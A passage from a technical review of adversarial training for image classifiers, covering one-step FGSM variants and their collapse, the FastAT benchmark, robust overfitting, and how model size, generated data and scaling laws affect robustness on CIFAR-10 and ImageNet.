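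The explanations partly overlap, since a noise-amplifying filter, a concentrated gradient or a separate pathway could each make the loss so curved that one step misses its peaks. The curvature account has the strongest support, because alignment falls before robustness does and removing the noise-amplifying filter restores it. Curvature alone does not explain why the network classifies FGSM examples so easily, but the backdoor account may help explain this.

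### How the radius decides the outcome

Mehouachi and Jabari used their explanation to design lp-FGSM, a one-step attack that lies between the l2 and l∞ steps:

$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

For the gradient (4, −2, 2, 1), p = ∞ gives the FGSM step, ε × (1, −1, 1, 1), and p = 4 gives ε × (0.85, −0.67, 0.67, 0.53). With p = 4, smaller gradient entries produce smaller changes. The method chooses p separately for each image and lowers it when the gradient is concentrated. A lower p also shortens the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a step with p = 32 is at most 78% as long as an FGSM step, so some of the benefit may come from the shorter step, as with the random start.

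They compared four one-step methods by training a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at several radii. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at the training radius, in percent:

| l∞ radius | FGSM | Random-start FGSM | N-FGSM | lp-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 74.7 | 71.5 | 73.1 | 76.1 |
| 4/255 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 59.8 | 62.1 |
| 8/255 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 41.7 | 42.4 |
| 12/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.2 | 32.1 |
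| 16/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.5 | 25.9 |

At 2/255 and 4/255, plain FGSM was more robust than both methods that add noise. At 8/255 it had no robustness, though its clean accuracy of 84.9% was the highest of the four.

The random-start result at 8/255 is unreliable. Another table in the same paper gives 0% accuracy for that method at that radius under PGD, even though PGD should be the easier test. The two figures must come from different networks. Random-start training begins to fail close to 8/255, so small differences between runs could determine whether it fails at that radius.

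The limit also depends on the dataset. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with plain FGSM at the commonly used radii of 2/255 and 4/255. At 6/255, random-start FGSM collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM remained stable. De Jorge and colleagues found the reverse at 6/255, where plain FGSM had 0.1% robust accuracy and random-start FGSM had 16.5%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat their ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so chance may explain the disagreement.

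On CIFAR-10, two-step PGD and "free" adversarial training also collapsed, both at larger radii than FGSM. Free training repeats each batch several times and uses every gradient computation for both the attack and the weight update.

### The FastAT benchmark

Papers on one-step methods often compare networks of different sizes after different amounts of training. Pan and Yao avoided this in the FastAT benchmark by giving every method the same network and schedule, with 100 epochs of training and no extra images. They ran each method with three random seeds and set aside some of the training images to choose the weights with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD. The tests use an l∞ radius of 8/255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, and training time on CIFAR-10:

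| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Seconds, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5 | 26.9 | 19.8 | 7,027 |
| NuAT | 50.1 | 14.4 | 10.2 | 2,937 |
| LIET | 50.0 | 26.6 | 19.9 | 2,605 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9 | 26.3 | 19.6 | 2,647 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.6 | 26.2 | 18.7 | 1,824 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 | 25.4 | 17.9 | 5,612 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 | 24.9 | 18.8 | 1,941 |
| Random-start FGSM | 43.1 | 21.4 | 16.3 | 1,902 |
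| FGSM | 37.3 | 16.6 | 14.9 | 1,996 |

Plain FGSM has 37.3% here instead of 0%, probably because the benchmark keeps weights from before the collapse.

N-FGSM is within three percentage points of PGD on every dataset and takes 28% of PGD's time on CIFAR-10. LIET and FGSM-PGI close most of the remaining gap but take about a third longer than N-FGSM. Both start the attack from a perturbed image and add a consistency term, which penalises differences between the network's outputs at the starting point and at the adversarial example. FGSM-PGI's starting point uses gradients from earlier in training, which requires a lot of memory (18.6 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6 GB for LIET).

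NuAT, which also penalises inconsistent outputs, was the best one-step method on CIFAR-10 but the worst on the other two datasets. ELLE averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points across the three runs, so at least one run probably collapsed. GradAlign took 35,944 seconds on Tiny-ImageNet, longer than PGD, which took 28,573.

Mehouachi and Jabari later ran lp-FGSM under the same protocol. It reached 46.8% on CIFAR-10 in about the same time as plain FGSM. Adding a noisy start and a consistency term raised this to 49.6% but took 1.4 times as long. When they kept these additions but replaced the lp step with an ordinary FGSM step, two of the three runs still reached about 49.3%, but the third collapsed at epoch 37. The noisy start and the consistency term therefore account for most of the added robustness, and the lp step mainly makes training more reliable. However, lp-FGSM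 without the additions still collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100 with the same setting.

### SORA and less familiar datasets

Most one-step methods owe their settings to experiments on a few standard datasets, whereas SORA adjusts its step size during training. Teymourian and colleagues derived the rule for this adjustment from a quadratic loss. Let v be the slope of the loss after a step of size α, divided by the slope before it, both measured in the direction of the step. The slope of a quadratic loss changes at a constant rate and reaches zero at

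$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-v}$$

In the quadratic example, the slope is 0.4 at the start and −0.4 at s = 8, so v = −1 and the formula gives s = 4, the peak. SORA replaces α in the numerator with a fixed 0.02 and averages v over recent batches. At a radius of 8/255, the step therefore stays at its maximum of 2ε while v is above about 0.68. Each pixel value then gets its own random step between 0 and α\*, which makes it harder for the network to learn which perturbed input the attack will produce.

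The results below are for networks trained and tested at 8/255, in percent:

| Method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5 | 0.4 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 74.9 | 1.9 | 49.4 | 15.5 |
| SORA | 84.9 | 35.5 | 57.3 | 18.6 |

N-FGSM worked on every dataset in the FastAT benchmark but had almost no robustness on PathMNIST, a dataset of medical images. SORA used the same settings on every dataset, and the other methods used the best settings from earlier papers, so the comparison measures how well each method works without retuning. Teymourian and his co-authors also searched for better settings for the other methods, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without considerably lowering robustness on other datasets.

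### Fine-tuning a robust network

FGSM training is much more stable when the network is already robust. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned two transformer networks, both adversarially trained on ImageNet, on five smaller datasets. Plain FGSM did not collapse at 4/255 or 8/255 in any combination of network, dataset and fine-tuning method they tried.

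For the Swin transformer, FGSM fine-tuning took a quarter of the time of seven-step PGD. Averaged over all five datasets, accuracy under PGD attack was 0.4 points lower at 4/255 and 1.4 points lower at 8/255, while clean accuracy was slightly higher. The differences were similarly small under AutoAttack, which was run on two of the datasets. At 8/255, adding GradAlign took 51% more time without improving average robustness, apparently because FGSM training had not collapsed without it.

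FGSM fine-tuning collapsed at 16/255 when all the weights were updated, but it remained stable up to 32/255 when only the final layer was trained, perhaps because the network's internal features could not change. FGSM also reduces computation only during fine-tuning, and the model must still be adversarially trained on ImageNet first.

### One-step training with an l2 budget

The one-step l2 attack takes a single step whose l2 length equals the radius. Mehouachi and Jabari trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with this attack and saw no collapse, while FGSM training at an l∞ radius of 8/255 collapsed.

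However, their l2 radius was only 32/255, or about 0.13, a quarter of the usual 0.5. An FGSM perturbation at 8/255 has an l2 length of 1.74, about 14 times as long. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the stability comes from the direction of the step and how much from its short length. Even at the usual l2 radius, the step would be less than a third as long as the FGSM step. The curvature account therefore predicts that one-step l2 training should be safer than FGSM training at that radius too, but this still needs a direct test.

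Fast-EG-l1 also starts from an l2 step, which makes one-step training workable under an l1 budget.

### When FGSM is a reasonable substitute

Plain FGSM is a good choice for small l∞ radii, up to about 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for fine-tuning an already robust network at up to 8/255. For training from scratch at 8/255, N-FGSM is a simple alternative, and LIET is more robust but takes longer to train. At 12/255 and above, one-step methods can avoid the collapse but still give less robustness than PGD. Two-step or ten-step PGD with GradAlign is safer at these radii but needs more compute.

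Compared with PGD, LIET saves about 74 minutes per run on CIFAR-10 and almost five hours on the larger Tiny-ImageNet. The savings on CIFAR-10 matter little when training one final network, but a great deal when searching over hundreds of settings.

Any one-step run needs regular PGD tests on held-out images and a saved copy of the best weights so far. On an unfamiliar dataset, a short PGD training run is also worth the compute, because N-FGSM's failure on PathMNIST would have been hard to predict from its results on CIFAR-10.

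## Model size, data and overfitting

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under l∞ perturbations rose from about 46% in 2017 to about 74% by 2024. Most of that rise came from larger networks, more training images and ways to avoid overfitting, while the attack used in training changed little.

### Why robustness takes a larger network

Adversarial training can require a more complicated decision boundary than ordinary training, because every allowed perturbation of a training image has to be on the correct side of the boundary, not just the image itself.

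Suppose each input has only two values. Class A has examples at (0, 1) and (4, 1), and class B has one at (2, 0). A horizontal line at height 0.5 separates them. With an l∞ radius of 0.6, each example becomes a square with sides of 1.2. The squares don't overlap, but no straight line separates the classes. The points (0, 0.5) and (4, 0.5) are in A's squares, so any line with both points on one side also has their midpoint, (2, 0.5), on that side, and the midpoint is in B's square. A bent boundary at height 1 − 0.5|x − 2| separates the squares, but a network needs two ReLU units to compute the bend.

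Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST with an l∞ radius of 0.3. They started with a small network that had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a hidden layer of 64 units, then repeatedly doubled its size. After PGD training, the small networks gave every image the same label. As the networks grew, the loss on adversarial examples fell.

The loss function helps explain this collapse. With ten equally common classes, a network that ignores the image and gives each class a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and no attack can raise it. If a small network cannot separate the perturbed classes, using the image may result in a loss above 2.3 under attack.

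### Robust overfitting

A network large enough to fit the adversarial training examples can still fail on new images. Rice and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% just after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% while robust training accuracy kept rising. Clean test accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period, so tracking it would not have revealed the overfitting.

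They found the same pattern on four datasets and under both norms they tried. The table gives robust test accuracy under PGD, in percent:

| Dataset | l∞, best | l∞, end | l2, best | l2, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0 | 54.4 | 74.8 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 43.2 | 37.5 |
| ImageNet | 37.3 | 14.5 | 37.0 | 5.2 |

The l2 drops were smaller on the first three datasets. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret. Rice and her co-authors continued training existing networks there, and accuracy swung widely between epochs. Clean accuracy fell by 13.5 points under l∞ and 23.1 under l2, so there may have been a problem besides robust overfitting. The paper also gives the ImageNet l2 radius as 3 in the training details but 76/255 in the results.

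Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the decline, and they lowered the peak. The simplest remedy was early stopping, which means testing the network during training and keeping the best weights. Early stopping changed the ranking of published methods. The reported robust accuracy of TRADES, 56.6%, was almost ten points above that of the original PGD training, but it came from weights saved soon after the first learning-rate cut. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Ordinary PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% under the same test attack with the same type of network.

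Choosing the best weights on the test set inflates the result slightly. A ResNet-18 reached 53.3% with weights chosen this way, compared with 53.1% with weights chosen on 1,000 held-out training images.

Other standard remedies for overfitting did worse than early stopping. Rice and her co-authors tried penalizing the weights, blanking out part of each image (cutout) and blending pairs of images (mixup). With these methods, the same type of network had between 44.8% and 51.2% robust accuracy at the end of training. Using smaller networks did not prevent overfitting either, since networks of every width they tried lost robustness late in training. The widest networks were the most robust, both at their best and at the end.

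Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that a large network can fit its adversarial training examples almost perfectly and still be robust on new ones, under conditions that include well-separated classes. The network size needed depends on how smooth the true classification function is. But they construct these networks explicitly, so the proof does not show that gradient training will find one.

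### Why robust learning can need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied training set size as a possible cause of overfitting in adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network fitted the training images even under attack, but its robust test accuracy was 47%, about 50 points below its training accuracy.

They analysed a simple problem with two classes and d features. The features of each class follow a normal distribution around a class mean, and the two means are opposite. The noise can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). One labelled example is then enough for an ordinary error rate of at most 1%. For an l∞ attacker with a constant radius ε up to 1/4, the number of examples n needed for robustness satisfies

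$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\ \le\ n\ \le\ c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

where c and c′ are constants. The lower limit applies to every learning method. With fewer examples, robust error stays close to 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

Suppose the data has 10,000 features, each with a mean of +1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier uses one labelled example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. Each weight contains much more noise than signal, but the noise mostly cancels in the sum over all the features, and the classifier gets over 99.9% of new examples right. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.25 can choose the sign of each change based on the sign of the weight. The noise in the weights then adds to the attack instead of cancelling, and accuracy falls to about 50%. Averaging four examples halves the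 noise in the weights and brings accuracy under attack back above 99.9%. The noise that the one-example classifier can tolerate without an attack grows as d^(1/4), where d is the number of features, so the number of examples needed to average that noise away under attack grows as √d.

The result depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer value removes the perturbation and needs no extra data. MNIST images are nearly black and white, which helps explain why robustness was much easier to achieve on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

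Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that in similar simple models, more data can widen the difference between the errors of robust and ordinary training on unaltered inputs before eventually narrowing it. Their result concerns clean accuracy, so it does not contradict the finding that robustness needs more examples.

### Unlabelled images and weight averaging

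Much of the extra data can be unlabelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai et al., 2019) splits robust error into an accuracy part, which needs labels, and a stability part, which needs none because it measures only whether the prediction changes under attack. The second term of the TRADES loss also measures stability without labels.

Rice and colleagues added 500,000 web images to the training data, with labels from an ordinary classifier. This raised the best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 53.3% to 59.8%, the only clear improvement they found over early stopping alone. Accuracy varied so much from epoch to epoch that the average at the end was only 52.9%, so saving the best weights still helped.

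Weight averaging reduces this kind of fluctuation. The training loop keeps a second set of weights, which follows the current weights θ slowly:

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow\tau\bar\theta+(1-\tau)\theta$$

With the common choice of τ = 0.995, the weight average reflects roughly the last 200 updates. Researchers test and keep the averaged network. Averaging accounts for the six-point gain of PGD training in Pan and Yao's benchmark, and most leading recipes now include it.

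### Images from diffusion models

Diffusion models supply training images without a new collection of photographs. Such a model learns to remove noise from images and can then produce new ones by starting from pure noise. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used an existing diffusion model, trained on CIFAR-10 alone, to generate up to 50 million images of chosen classes, and mixed them with the originals in every batch. They used TRADES with weight averaging. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent; the first row is an earlier result by Gowal and colleagues:

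| Generated images | WideResNet-28-10, l∞ | WideResNet-70-16, l∞ | WideResNet-28-10, l2 | WideResNet-70-16, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.1 | – | 74.5 |
| 1 million | 63.4 | 65.5 | 80.0 | 81.2 |
| 50 million | 67.2 | 70.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

The l∞ radius is 8/255 and the l2 radius is about 0.5. For the larger network, generated images added 13.6 points under l∞ and 10.4 under l2. The images don't account for the whole gain, because the runs with 50 million of them also lasted four or five times as many epochs. Wang and colleagues report that the generated data eliminated robust overfitting, which made such long runs worthwhile.

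Image quality can make up for quantity. The smaller network reached 63.4% with one million of the new images, matching an earlier group's result with 100 million images from an older diffusion model. Better labels may explain part of the gain, because the new images came with known classes, whereas the older ones had to be labeled by a classifier.

The benefit of generated images also depends on the generator's training data. On Tiny-ImageNet, images from a generator trained on the same dataset raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%, while images from one trained on the full ImageNet raised it to 31.3%. Generated images can therefore pass on information from real photographs that the classifier never saw.

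### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson and three colleagues, asks how far more data and larger networks could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, in more than 200 runs. They then fitted the test loss to a formula. For generated images as good as real ones, it is

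$$L(N,D)=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last remains even if both are infinite.

Across the study's runs, robust accuracy was close to 1.26 − 0.75L, so a loss L of 0.48 corresponds to 90%, the predicted ceiling. This ceiling depends on the assumptions. A second version of the formula gives a final loss of 0.52 and a ceiling of about 87%, while images from one of the best generators in the study give a loss of 0.56 and a ceiling of about 84%. These figures extrapolate well beyond any measured accuracy, and the formula covers only l∞ training at 8/255.

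The law also implied that the best earlier network, the WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it saw. With the same computation, a network with 79 million weights trained on more data reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the larger network.

Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a network with 366 million weights on 300 million different generated images, repeating some for a total of 500 million. They also added one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The network reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy.

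### The images that people get wrong

A ceiling below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula or from the test itself. To find out which, the same group had three of its members and GPT-4 label the 2,629 adversarial test images that its best network misclassified. With no time limit, the three people were right on about 64% of the adversarial images on average, 25 percentage points less than on the originals.

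Assuming people would also classify the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set is 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The group judged 727 images invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. For example, one picture of a horse had come to look like a dog. The ten-step attack used in training had a similar effect on that picture, so some training examples probably also have wrong labels.

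Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%.

The close match between 90.5% and 90% is weaker evidence than it looks, because three colleagues are a small sample and nobody checked the 7,371 images. The attack also targeted one network, and attacks on a more robust network might mislead people more often. The invalid images are still good evidence that a score of 100% at this radius is neither possible nor desirable.

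### Diffusion features as a training aid

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses the diffusion model's internal values as well as its images. During training, a frozen diffusion model processes a slightly noisy copy of the original image, and an added loss term trains the classifier to produce similar internal values on the adversarial version. The finished classifier is no slower because it doesn't need the diffusion model after training.

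On CIFAR-10 without generated images, this alignment raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 from 55.3% to 57.7% and its clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2%. The gain shrinks as data grows, and with 50 million generated images and a vision transformer, robust accuracy rose only from 71.3% to 72.0%. The 72.0% is below the 73.7% reached in 2024, though the newer run used a sixth as many different images.

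A control experiment suggests that the diffusion model's training objective matters. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a similar network trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy fell from 64.1% to 62.6%, which is lower than the result without alignment.

### Training at ImageNet scale

They also trained two ImageNet networks against l∞ attacks of radius 4/255, starting from weights that a large self-supervised model, DINOv3, supplied. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent:

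| Training | ConvNeXt-B, l∞ 4/255 | ConvNeXt-B, l2 2 | ViT-B/16, l∞ 4/255 | ViT-B/16, l2 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 49.4 | 40.0 | 51.6 | 53.3 |
| With alignment | 51.8 | 44.7 | 53.0 | 55.4 |
| With 4 million generated images | 54.3 | 43.5 | 54.9 | 50.8 |
| With both | 56.4 | 47.6 | 55.5 | 55.8 |

The networks were trained under l∞, so the l2 columns show how well that training carries over to l2, not what l2 training could achieve. Generated images improved both networks' results under l∞ but lowered the transformer's l2 accuracy by 2.5 points. Alignment improved the results in every column. The network that did best under l∞ had 76.3% clean accuracy.

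Scale also helps without adversarial training, at least against other kinds of attack. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks did not include PGD. They had no norm limit and included geometric masks, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. Ten times as much training data was associated with a 3.2-point fall in the attacks' success rate, and a model ten times as large with a 13.4-point fall. Larger models were usually trained on more data, so these trends partly measure the same thing. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected dataset, and models trained on about 155 times as much data came close to its robustness but did not match it.

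### What the next few points would cost

Under the CIFAR-10 scaling law, training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, where N is the size of the network and D is the size of the dataset. If both grow in the best proportion, the avoidable part of the loss falls roughly as the computation to the power −0.12. Ten times as much computation therefore closes about a quarter of the remaining gap to the accuracy ceiling. With today's generators, that ceiling is 84%, so accuracy would rise by two or three points from 74%.

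At 10²⁵ operations, about 7,000 times the 2024 run, the formula gives a robust accuracy of about 80% with existing image generators and 86% with perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take around 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors they considered.

Better methods have improved robustness with far less data and training than scaling up. The newer diffusion model matched the older one's results with one million images instead of 100 million. Training for 400 epochs with alignment gave slightly higher robust accuracy than 800 epochs without it. A curve fitted to one recipe cannot predict such improvements, so 10³⁰ is an estimate of what current methods would need, and a strong reason to look for others.
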